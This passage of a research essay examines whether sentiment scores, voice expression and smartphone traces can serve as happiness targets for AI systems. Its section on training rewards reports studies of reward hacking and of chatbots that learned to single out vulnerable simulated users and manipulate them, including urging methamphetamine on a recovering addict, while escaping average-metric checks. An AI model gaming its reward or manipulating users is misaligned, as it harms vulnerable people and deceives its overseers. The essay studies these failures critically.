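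A system can exploit that politeness by sounding delighted. When Tech Brew (2025) tried EVI 2, the system opened by saying how glad it was that the reporter had reached out, in a voice the interface labeled with interest, joy and contentment. The reporter found it more expressive than most chatbots and slightly exhausting, like small talk with an overly emotive stranger. One reporter's impression is weak evidence, but a polite reply to such a greeting is a poor measure of how someone's day is going.

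A company that measures expression can still pursue sales. Marketplace (2024) described a hypothetical assistant that notices its owner is tired and irritable every afternoon and mentions a discount on Frappuccinos. Ben Bland, who helped write industry standards for empathic AI, told the program that people are more vulnerable to unnecessary purchases in certain emotional states. The drink might even make the owner sound happier for half an hour, so selling it would serve both the expression target and the sales target.

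#### What the company does in 2026

Cowen and several engineers joined Google DeepMind in January 2026 under a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Andrew Ettinger took over Hume AI, which had by then ended support for the first two versions of EVI. The company closed its original expression measurement service in June 2026 but has since introduced a newer one for voices and faces.

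Hume AI now describes its business as data and evaluation for other companies' voice AI. One product draws on the judgments of many human listeners to answer questions about a recording, such as which emotion a customer is showing. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes another product, a voice-system benchmark built from more than a million individual ratings.

Hume AI still sells rewards for training. Its *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that the reward should come from large numbers of human raters who judge whether a reply sounded appropriate. It also argues that this score should be kept separate from the score for task completion, so that a system cannot earn points for warmth by neglecting what the customer asked for. In 2024, Cowen had dismissed human ratings as superficial and error-prone.

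Raters are harder to charm than the user, and they may penalize an assistant that gushes. But they judge how the system sounds to them, so a lonely user could feel no better after a reply that every rater thought perfect.

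## Sentiment in written and spoken words

Text is easy to collect because people constantly write messages, reviews and posts that computers already store. Speech can be scored the same way once software has transcribed it. The best voice network in the previous section predicted valence unusually well because it had picked up words from the audio, so words evidently carry information that tone does not. But people choose their words more deliberately than their pitch, and often with an audience in mind.

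### Three ways to score a message

The oldest way to measure sentiment in text is to count words from a list. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program widely used in psychology, calculates the share of a text's words that appear on its lists of positive and negative emotion words. As Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, some lists also weight each word, so that "furious" counts for more than "annoyed". Others add rules for context, so that "hardly annoyed" and "very annoyed!" get different scores.

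A trained classifier learns from messages that people have already labeled. Given a new message, it estimates the probability that the message is negative, neutral or positive. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, turned these probabilities into a score from 0 to 10:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

The newest method is to have a large language model estimate happiness from text. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) gave a small Japanese model one diary entry at a time and prompted it to estimate the writer's happiness as a whole number from 0 to 10.

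Suppose a nurse texts a friend: "Pretty terrible shift, but thanks for asking lol."

| Method | How it treats the message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "Pretty", "thanks" and "lol" are positive and "terrible" is negative, out of eight words | 37.5% positive, 12.5% negative |
| Trained classifier | Probabilities of 0.75 for negative, 0.15 for neutral and 0.10 for positive | 1.75 out of 10 |
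| Large language model | A polite complaint from someone who has had a bad day | 3 out of 10 |

The classifier's probabilities and the language model's answer are invented, but the word list's mistake is real. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) mentions that "pretty" counts as positive even in "pretty terrible". The classifier and the language model can both use the rest of the sentence. They also measure slightly different things, since the classifier rates the message and the language model estimates how the nurse feels.

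The methods also give different results on real texts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, a language model's scores for daily texts correlated with LIWC's at 0.63 for positive emotion but only 0.08 for anxiety. A company that switched methods would in effect be measuring a different kind of anxiety.

Length can also affect a sentiment score more than content does. VADER, a word list with rules for context, adds up its word scores to a total *x* and reports *x* / √(*x*² + 15). A total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 40 gives 0.995. Munin and colleagues found that 99.2% of their conversation transcripts, which averaged about 2,800 words, scored 1, the maximum. Only 4.7% of stories of about 480 words did. A system rewarded for this score could maximize it by keeping people talking.

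### What individual writers say they feel

Good software now judges how positive a message sounds about as well as a person does, but human readers are a poor standard. Ye and colleagues' classifier agreed with the average of two human raters at 0.82, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.80.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled each of their posts with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as neutral. Other people and five language models then tried to infer those labels. The language models reached an average F1 of 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached 0.32, and readers who differed from the writer reached 0.28. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but no reader can recover what a writer left out. The writers also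 labeled what their posts expressed, which may not be how they felt, so someone who posted a joke on a miserable evening would correctly label it as amusement.

Word lists have performed poorly in studies that compare people's words with their feelings. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, drew on four experience-sampling studies of young adults who used Facebook. The emotion words in people's posts did not predict how they reported feeling, or the reverse. Human judges' ratings of the same posts did predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained some information about feeling that word counts missed.

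Jessie Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, found much the same in speech. For a week, 185 students wore a recorder that captured snippets of their conversations, and they reported their emotions four times a day. LIWC's emotion scores had no significant relation to those reports, either within a student over time or between students, although the study could reliably detect within-person associations as small as about 0.12. Observers, who heard tone as well as words in the recordings, did better, with a within-person association of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion.

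The number of words a student spoke had a within-person association of 0.20 with positive emotion, stronger than that of any list of emotion words. Talking may cheer people up, or people may talk more when they are cheerful. A system rewarded for increasing the number of words spoken would get no reward when someone enjoyed a quiet afternoon.

How closely positive language tracks feeling depends heavily on the occasion for speaking or writing. Munin and colleagues analyzed 193 filmed stories in which people described some of the best and worst events of their lives. Across six word-list measures, positive language correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with how positive the speakers said they had felt. In 602 written accounts of rejecting someone, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.20. Thousands of transcripts of strangers getting to know each other by video showed no consistent link (−0.14 to 0.07).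 Positive words in those conversations were weakly linked to happy faces, so two markers can correlate with each other even when neither is a good measure of feeling.

#### Studies with language models

Language models have improved the measurement of sentiment, most clearly when writers have been asked to describe their day or their feelings. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 7,680 survey responses from 97 adolescents. Text explained 11% to 38% of the variation in negative emotions across the whole group, but on average only 6% to 11% of the variation within one person over time. Ratings by a GPT model explained around 10%, more than word lists did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The share explained ranged from almost nothing for some adolescents to 41% for others.

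Hayashi and colleagues reported stronger results from Japanese office workers, who wrote about three lines a day and rated the day's happiness from 0 to 10. They trained a classifier on 92 employees of one company, then tested it and a language model on 11 employees of another. For 9 of the 11, at least one method's scores correlated with the person's ratings at 0.40 or higher, and the highest correlation was 0.81. Of the other two, one often used the phrase "A nice day that...", and neither method's scores were related to how that person's days had gone. The other rated every day 8, which left no variation to track.

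*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) compared 9,977 baseball fans' ratings of a game with a language model's predictions from their written comments. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point, but if most fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, a program that always answered 9 would do as well. The study also compared different people, so it doesn't show whether a model could detect a change in one fan's mood.

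To change people's moods, Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to visit a church, a shopping mall or a park, or to watch a video of one. Before and after, participants described their feelings in five short phrases and filled in a standard questionnaire. The paper, *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, reports that the phrases captured changes that the questionnaire's rating scales did not.

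Free text may be a richer form of self-report than numerical ratings. But participants were answering the question "How do you feel right now?", so the experiment provides little evidence about the sentiment of text written for other purposes, such as an email to a supplier.

### Counties and countries

Some researchers score whole populations instead of individuals, hoping that personal quirks will average out. Facebook published a "Gross National Happiness" index based on positive and negative words in millions of daily status updates. The index rose on national holidays, which made it look plausible. *Can Well Being Be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates* (Ning Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared it with life-satisfaction questionnaires completed by an average of 34 users a day over a year. The correlation was negative but not significant. Thirty-four people a day is a small sample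 of a country. Life satisfaction may also barely move from day to day, though the study averaged the results over weeks, months and half-years as well.

In a much larger test, *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 US counties and ran a parallel analysis on individual Facebook users.

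| Scoring method | Correlation with wellbeing across counties | Correlation with wellbeing across 2,321 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Trained models | Up to 0.64 | Under 0.25 |

Counties whose residents used more positive words tended to be less satisfied with life. Much of this pattern came from "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of all the positive words and were more common in less happy counties. Removing them changed LIWC's correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

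The trained models' correlation of 0.64 is strong, but it is a poor reason to use sentiment as a target. Jaidka and colleagues found that most of the links between language and wellbeing shrank considerably after adjusting for income and education. The models had partly learned how people write in prosperous places. If a campaign persuaded people in a poor county to tweet like people in a rich one, the county's predicted wellbeing would rise without any change in wages or rents. Even a model that ranked counties perfectly would not show whether an individual resident felt better from one day to the next.

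### Raising the score and leaving the day as it was

The simplest way to raise average sentiment is to remove unhappy messages. If a forum gets 600 cheerful and 400 unhappy posts a day, blocking half of the unhappy ones raises the cheerful share from 60% to 75%, but it probably doesn't make the people whose posts were blocked any happier.

#### The Facebook feed experiment

A platform can also filter what people read to try to change what they write. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) tested this in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* by altering the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Comparison groups had posts removed from their feeds at random.

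| Change to the feed | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | Down 0.10 percentage points | Up 0.04 percentage points |
| Fewer negative posts | Up 0.06 percentage points | Down 0.07 percentage points |

The largest of these changes is one word in a thousand. Only a very large experiment could have detected it, but it adds up to many words across hundreds of millions of users.

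The experiment's outcome was a LIWC word count, and nobody asked the users how they felt, although the title refers to emotional contagion. Kross and colleagues later found that this kind of measure was unrelated to Facebook users' feelings. Users may have caught their friends' moods, or they may have matched the tone of what they had just read. The experiment is direct evidence that filtering a feed changes the sentiment of what people write, but it leaves open how filtering affects their experience. Many people objected that users had not knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal published an expression of concern.

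#### Pressure and scripts

People adjust their words to their audience even without a filter. *Once More With Feeling*, an observational study of millions of Facebook posts, found that people with larger and more varied networks of friends shared fewer emotions. People with large networks may differ in other ways, but someone might understandably hesitate to tell their boss, their cousins and an old schoolteacher about a bad week all at once. If an employer began scoring diaries like those in Hayashi and colleagues' study, every employee would have a reason to write more positively than they felt.

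Scripts make the adjustment compulsory. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness*, reported in February that Burger King was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants. A voice called Patty answers employees' questions about recipes and tells managers when the drink machine runs low. The system can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers.

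Burger King told the Associated Press that it meant Patty to be a coaching tool, not a way to track individual employees. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company said. It described the key words as one of many signals that help managers understand service.

Even as one signal, the count is a crude substitute for friendliness. An employee who mumbles "Welcome, order please, thank you" at every car would get a higher count than one who asks a regular customer how the new baby is sleeping but uses none of the counted words. If managers praised teams with high counts, employees would learn to say the words more often, whatever the company intended. Durbin's report mentions no measure of how customers or employees felt. Research on surface acting gives some reason to worry about how required cheerfulness affects employees.

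#### Asking for thanks

A chatbot can raise its users' sentiment scores by ending each conversation with "Did that help?" Most people will type something like "Yes, thank you!" out of politeness, and any of the three scoring methods will probably rate that as positive.

In a trial by Ye and colleagues, students practiced mindfulness skills for 30 days. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one that also led them through exercises based on dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. The researchers calculated the change in sentiment from each student's first message in a session to the last. They also asked students to choose an emoji for their mood before and after practice.

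| Average change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with exercises | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of messages | 1.59 | 4.28 | 0.99 (p = 0.02) |
| Mood chosen by the student | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 (p = 0.23) |

Sentiment rose far more than mood in both groups, and only the difference in sentiment was statistically significant. The exercises may still have improved mood quite a lot, because with 27 students in the comparison, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

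One possible explanation for the gap between 4.28 and 0.61 is that students opened a session by describing a problem and closed it by finishing an exercise or saying goodbye. If a student starts with "I can't face my exam" and ends with "OK, thanks!", the sentiment score rises even if the student is just as afraid of the exam. Ye and colleagues caution that the score reflects language, not emotional state, and they used it only to evaluate the chatbot. If a developer trained a chatbot to raise the same score, the chatbot would be rewarded for eliciting grateful goodbyes, whether or not users felt better.

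### Writing about painful events

Low sentiment can also accompany an activity that benefits people. In 1986 James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked 46 students to write for 15 minutes on four consecutive days. Some wrote about trivial topics and others about the most upsetting experiences of their lives. Students who wrote about both the facts and their feelings tended to be more upset immediately afterwards, but made fewer visits to the student health center over the next six months.

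Researchers have repeated this kind of experiment many times and found smaller effects than early enthusiasm suggested. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations across psychological and physical outcomes. If that is right, about 56% of people who write about painful events end up better off than the average person in the comparison group, compared with the 50% expected if writing had no effect. Lian Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 experiments with longer follow-ups found that expressive writing reduced depression, anxiety and stress by about 0.12 standard deviations. The benefit appeared weeks or months after the writing, not immediately.

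A diary app rewarded for cheerful entries would steer its users away from these topics. On average they would lose only a little, though someone with a painful secret and nobody to tell might lose more. Waiting longer before scoring the result, as Hibbard's planner would, helps only if the later measure can detect the benefit of writing about them, and a slight drop in anxiety may not show up in the wording of someone's shopping lists and work emails.

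In 1997, Pennebaker, Tracy Mayne and Martha Francis reanalyzed six studies in which people wrote about painful events. They found that health improved more in people who used many positive words and a moderate number of negative ones. It improved less in people who used very few or very many negative words. A system that minimizes negative words would push people below the moderate number associated with more improvement.

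### Sentiment as a training reward

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people. The rewards included the sentiment of the person's replies, as scored by a network trained to predict emojis, and other signs such as laughter and long conversations. The researchers also penalized the chatbots for drifting too far from ordinary language, because training on such rewards without this penalty can produce nonsense. New users then talked to the chatbots and rated qualities such as fluency and empathy, but the researchers did not measure the users' wellbeing.

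Much of the recent work replaces the person with a simulation. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a small language model to comfort people. Another language model played the user, with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, this simulated user updated its emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100, and the final score divided by 100 became the reward. Training raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time.

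The same language model simulated the users in training and, by default, in the test, so the trained model may have learned what raises that particular simulator's scores. On everyday small talk, which was not in its training, its score rose much less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Wang, Ma and colleagues varied the simulated users widely to make the reward harder to exploit. They also note that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which supports using the score to measure how empathetic replies are. Because the users were simulated, these results don't measure any real person's wellbeing.

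*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies a similar method to chatbots that handle practical requests. At each point in a conversation, the system tries several replies on a simulated user, who reacts with a positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) emotion. A reply earns reward for doing better than the alternatives, so one that leaves an angry user neutral is still rewarded if the others left them angry. This is sensible for bad news, which even the kindest reply can't make pleasant. But the reward again doesn't measure a real user's feelings.

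The customer-service chatbot in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) is meant to extract useful information from customers during a conversation. It receives a large reward when a simulated user provides the information and a penalty when the user refuses or expresses annoyance. The reward does not account for real customers' wellbeing, so a customer who provided the information but hid their annoyance would count as a success.

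*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Eric Han and colleagues at Meta, used heart reactions from real users as a training signal. The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart, then rewarded a chatbot for replies the model scored as likely to get one. In live tests, users gave 28% more hearts. The researchers also reported reward hacking, meaning that the chatbot found ways to earn reward that its designers had not wanted, and they had to balance hearts against other goals. They did not measure whether users' lives or moods improved.

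In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues examined how bad such hacking could get. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, a few of whom would approve of harmful replies. One model told a simulated recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who checked average satisfaction, or read a small random sample of conversations, could easily have missed the manipulation.

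## Smartphone traces of behavior

Sentiment scores depend on people writing or speaking, but a phone records where it is, how it moves and when someone unlocks it even on days when its owner sends no messages. Researchers hoped these records would reveal mood without any effort from the user, because people who are depressed often stay in, sleep badly and see their friends less.

### From coordinates to location entropy

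*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest projects, used an app on students' phones to log location, calls, screen unlocks and nearby Bluetooth devices. Nearby devices are a rough sign that a student is with other people. Fitbits counted the students' steps and estimated their sleep. Without a wristband, software can roughly estimate sleep from long periods when the phone is still and its screen is off. Some projects also log typing rhythm, separately from the content of the text.

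Software then condenses these logs into features, numbers that each summarize a stretch of time. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) describes a typical procedure. An app records the phone's coordinates every three minutes, and a program groups nearby coordinates into places. The place where the phone spends most of its time between midnight and 6 a.m. is labeled "home", and any reading within 100 meters of it counts as time at home.

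Location entropy measures how evenly someone's time is spread over the places they visit. If *pᵢ* is the share of the day spent at place *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

When someone splits a day equally among four places, each share is 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy is *H* = 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. When someone stays at home all day, the only share is 1 and log₂(1) is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits.

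| Day | Hours at each place | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four places, equal time at each | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 bits |
| Home, office and a sick parent's hospital ward | 12, 6, 6 | 1.5 bits |
| Office, then home with friends over for dinner | 18, 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Home all day | 24 | 0 bits |

The formula doesn't account for what the places are, so the day at the hospital scores higher than the dinner with friends. Many studies also use normalized entropy, which divides *H* by log₂ of the number of places, so an even split between two or more places always scores 1. A day in one place gives 0 divided by 0, so programmers have to handle it separately.

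Researchers also have to decide how to treat gaps in location data. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) tracked 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety and related disorders. Their app logged a location only when the phone detected a move, so they usually coded a two-hour gap as 120 minutes at home unless the patient had reported traveling. They did this for about a fifth of their samples. The rule is sensible, but a phone left at home produces the same record whether or not the patient went out.

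### Predicting who is depressed

StudentLife, which followed 48 Dartmouth College students through a ten-week term in 2013, helped start the field. In a two-week study of 28 adults, *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Sohrab Saeb and colleagues, 2015) found that people with more depressive symptoms stayed at home more, visited fewer places and divided their time among them less evenly. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in the StudentLife data, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.46 for several location features. With only 48 students, the 95% interval for the −0.43 correlation is roughly −0.17 to −0.64.

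The correlations shrank when more studies were included. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. Depression correlated at −0.25 with distance traveled, −0.13 with location entropy and 0.10 with time at home. Even these correlations may be overstated, because the team found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The correlations also compare different people. Only three studies reported correlations within one person over time, and their results varied too much to combine.

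Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, tested whether a method that worked on a campus would work across a country. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression; guessing gives 0.5. The same procedure had an AUC of 0.82 among 57 students but 0.57 among 5,262 app users across the United States. Demographic facts such as age did slightly better (0.59) without any tracking.

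When Müller and colleagues trained separate models for narrower groups, such as young city dwellers, the average AUC was only 0.52. This is evidence against the natural explanation that students lead similar lives, so that staying in stands out in a student but not in a retired farmer. Small groups leave little data to learn from, but the larger groups did no better.

GLOBEM covered 497 students over four years, with ten weeks of tracking each spring. Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms on whether a student's questionnaire showed at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of such cases correctly identified and the share of other cases correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.50. When an algorithm learned from the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the rest, the best score was 0.69. When tested on a year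 excluded from its training data, the same algorithm scored 0.50, and the best of the others scored 0.55.

Part of the reason may be that daily routines identify people. Given 50 days of data from each participant, a simple program could match another day to the correct one of 705 student-years 46% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing. A program that recognizes a student, like a voice model that recognizes a patient, could repeat the student's usual answer without detecting any change in mood. The first GLOBEM test therefore mixes differences between people with changes within each person.

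### Predicting how someone feels now

A happiness optimizer needs to know whether one person feels better than before. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 momentary reports, along with phone and Fitbit data, from 282 students at a Korean university, and trained models to classify each report as high or low. The table gives the best AUC for each kind of test.

| What the model had to predict | Pleasantness | Stress |
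|---|---|---|
| Later moments from students it had learned from | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Moments from new students in the same year | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Moments from another year's study | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The top row is the closest to an optimizer's task, but even there the model identified the more pleasant of two moments only about 60% of the time. The drop in the bottom row could come from new phones, new questions or the pandemic as well as from new people.

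Zhu and colleagues tested how much phone data improves on simply predicting that people will feel the way they usually do. In their study, 133 adults rated their feelings five times a day for two weeks. Each person's own average explained 40% of the variation in later negative affect and 36% of the variation in later positive affect. A large model that combined phone data with the person's earlier ratings explained 45% of the variation in negative affect, but it did not improve the prediction of positive affect. Without those earlier ratings, phone data did not significantly improve either prediction.

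The team also measured how each phone feature was associated with affect within individuals, and no association exceeded 0.06. People felt slightly better after hours spent in more varied places (higher location entropy) and slightly worse after hours with more phone calls. If someone's location entropy were in the top 1% of their usual range, their expected positive affect would be about 0.16 standard deviations above their average.

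Hammelrath and colleagues studied patients, who had more distress to detect and also wore smartwatches. Each patient's own average explained 51.2% of the variation in negative affect, and the best model explained 52.0%. For patients whose data weren't used to train the model, sensor data explained almost none of the variation. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* notes that earlier studies linking sensors to momentary states had trained and tested their models on the same participants.

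Language models may help with predictions about new people. In *TimeSRL* (2026), a model turns sensor readings into a written description of someone's behavior, then predicts the outcome from that description alone. Its results suggest that such descriptions transfer between people and devices better than raw numbers do. *OAK-Mind* (2026), a more recent language-model system, still lists generalization as a challenge for the field. A better model also wouldn't solve the problem of someone changing the behavior on purpose.

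### Changing the trace

#### Errands and prompts

An app rewarded for location entropy could send its user to the pharmacy, the bank and the post office on three separate trips. Zhu and colleagues' data offer a little support for getting out, but their participants went out for their own reasons, and they felt slightly worse while at work. In the 2004 study that introduced the day reconstruction method, 909 employed women in Texas rated commuting among the least pleasant parts of their day. These findings are indirect evidence that extra travel need not feel good. Pointless errands might leave mood unchanged or lower it, but this is a conjecture, because none of these studies assigned errands.

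More movement can also be a bad sign. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review, describes a study in which greater mobility was associated with symptoms of mania. A system that maximized the number of places a person visited would treat the start of a manic episode as an improvement.

Notifications can prompt outings, at least for a while. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) gave 44 adults an app that decided at random, up to five times a day for six weeks, whether to suggest some activity. A suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average, though this just missed statistical significance. The effect was much larger at the start and faded over the weeks. The trial's outcome was steps, so it doesn't show whether people enjoyed the walks.

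The case for prompting phone calls is weaker still. In Zhu and colleagues' data, negative affect was slightly higher in hours with more calls. This may be because people call someone when they are upset, and a prompted call to an old friend could be pleasant. But a system rewarded for the number of calls would earn the same reward for an unpleasant call.

The prompts themselves may do harm. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, cite field experiments in which people reported better attention when their phones delivered fewer notifications or delivered them in batches. An app that sends more notifications to get people moving could distract them all day for a few hundred extra steps.

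#### Faked steps

Online shops sell motorized cradles that rock a phone so that it counts steps. At 110 steps a minute, a cradle produces 10,000 steps in about an hour and a half. Hammelrath and colleagues discarded step rates above 200 a minute, because even elite runners rarely reach them. That filter removes sensor errors, but it would not remove steps from a cradle running at walking pace.

People who fake a step count, for example by putting a fitness tracker on a dog, don't get the exercise that could improve their mood, although they may enjoy a discount or a place at the top of a leaderboard. We can only guess how often people would cheat a happiness optimizer, but it probably depends on what the system offers them for a high count.

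#### Sedatives and recorded sleep

Short sleep was among the features most strongly linked to depressive symptoms in GLOBEM, although the correlations were only a little above 0.1. A system rewarded for hours of sleep might recommend a sedative. Jennifer Glass and colleagues (2005) pooled 24 trials of sedatives in people aged 60 or over with insomnia. The drugs added about 25 minutes of sleep a night compared with placebo, but daytime fatigue was nearly four times as common. These results show that a sleep marker can improve while people's days get worse in at least one respect, though the trials did not measure overall experienced wellbeing.

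Sleeping pills help some people feel better. Maurizio Fava and colleagues (2006) studied 545 patients with both depression and insomnia. Over eight weeks, those who took the sedative eszopiclone with an antidepressant improved more than those who took the antidepressant with a placebo, partly because the depression scale included questions about sleep. A doctor would prescribe the pill for patients like these, but a system that counted hours of sleep might also recommend it to someone who already sleeps well.

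An optimizer that relied on a phone's estimate of sleep could succeed without the drug. If it persuaded people to leave their phones on a shelf from nine in the evening, the phones would record long, unbroken sleep, even for people who lay awake until three. How people would respond is conjecture, but the error follows from using a still phone as a sign of sleep.

#### Leaving the phone behind

If someone leaves their phone at home and spends the day hiking with friends, the phone will record a location entropy of 0 bits, no steps and 24 hours at home. The day looks terrible by these measures but excellent by screen time, so two markers from the same phone can push a system in opposite directions.

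Among the students Müller and colleagues studied, having fewer location records was one of the best predictors of depression. Perhaps depressed students moved less, so their phones recorded less, or perhaps they let the battery run down. Either way, a system trained on those students' data would learn to treat a full record as a sign of health, and it could raise its score by reminding people to carry their phones everywhere. No study here tested how that would affect mood, but the evidence on phone use suggests that it could well be the wrong advice.

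### When changing the behavior helped

Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada and randomly assigned them to block mobile internet for two weeks, either immediately or after a two-week wait. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Average screen time in the group that started immediately fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, while the waiting group's fell only from 336 to 322.

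| Group | Wellbeing before (1 to 7) | Wellbeing after two weeks | Average mood during the two weeks (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet blocked | 4.65 | 5.05 | 6.62 |
| Waiting | 4.45 | 4.54 | 6.02 |

The wellbeing score combined life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings. People rated their current mood by text message four times a week. The difference in mood was 0.33 standard deviations, so about 63% of the blocking group would have felt better than the average person in the waiting group. The waiting group's wellbeing also rose when its mobile internet was later blocked. These results are direct evidence that blocking mobile internet can help.

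The trial has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block active for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who did not comply, which makes the benefit more impressive, but about a third of participants never completed all three surveys. Most participants already wanted to use their phones less. They also knew what the study was about, and some may have reported the improvement they expected. Performance on a computerized attention test also improved, which is harder to attribute to biased answers, though it doesn't show that people felt better.

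Participants reported spending more time seeing people in person, exercising and being outdoors, and they slept slightly longer. These changes statistically accounted for part of the improvement in wellbeing. The analysis can't prove that they caused it, but it fits the idea that people benefited from how they used the freed time. A system rewarded for low screen time could reach 161 minutes in other ways, such as draining the battery or moving the same videos to a tablet, and we would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

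The lowest screen time is also not necessarily the best. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment that assigned people to give up their phones for a week, use them an hour less each day or carry on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable in the people who had only cut back. An optimizer that minimized screen time would have taken the phones away. The participants estimated their own phone use, and people are poor at making such estimates.

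Adding steps may help less than cutting phone use, so a system rewarded for steps could pick the less effective change. In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, using the phone an hour less each day for two weeks improved mental health more than adding half an hour of daily physical activity over the same period. People who did both had roughly the same longer-term benefit as those who only cut phone use, but the exercise seemed to ease their early craving for the phone.

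#### Behavioral activation

Depressed people often stop doing things they used to enjoy, which leaves them with fewer pleasant experiences and can deepen the depression. Behavioral activation is a psychological treatment meant to reverse this. Patients keep a diary of what they do and how they feel while doing it. With a therapist, they look for activities that bring pleasure, a sense of accomplishment or contact with people they care about. They schedule more of these activities in small steps, without waiting until they feel like doing them. At the next session they review how each one went and change the plan.

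David Ekers and colleagues (2014) pooled 26 randomized trials and found that depressive symptoms were about 0.74 standard deviations lower after behavioral activation than in comparison groups, many of which received little or no treatment. Trevor Mazzucchelli and colleagues (2010) measured wellbeing instead of symptoms, included people without depression, and found a benefit of about 0.52 standard deviations. Patients know they are getting therapy and may value the therapist's attention, so some of the benefit may come from these rather than the activities. A larger British trial of 440 depressed adults found that behavioral activation worked about as well as cognitive behavioral therapy, an established treatment.

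Many patients who recover through behavioral activation probably go out more, and their phones would record more places and more steps. An app could produce the same record by sending people to as many places. But in behavioral activation, the change in the phone trace is a by-product. The patient and therapist choose an activity for what it gives the patient, and they use the patient's own account to decide whether to keep it. The change was also a by-product in the internet-blocking trial, where participants decided for themselves how to fill the time.

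The difference matters most when a helpful activity scores poorly in the phone data. Suppose a patient's diary shows that she feels better after playing the piano at home and that trips to the shopping center wear her out. Her therapist would suggest more piano and fewer trips. Following that advice would lower her location entropy, so a system rewarded for raising it would encourage her to make more trips.

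## Combining markers and checking for divergence

Many tricks affect only one marker, so the natural remedy is to reward a system for the average of several. For example, a motorized cradle can make a phone record thousands of steps, but it doesn't change the owner's voice or heartbeat. A system rewarded for the average of all three markers would gain less from recommending a cradle than if it were rewarded for steps alone.

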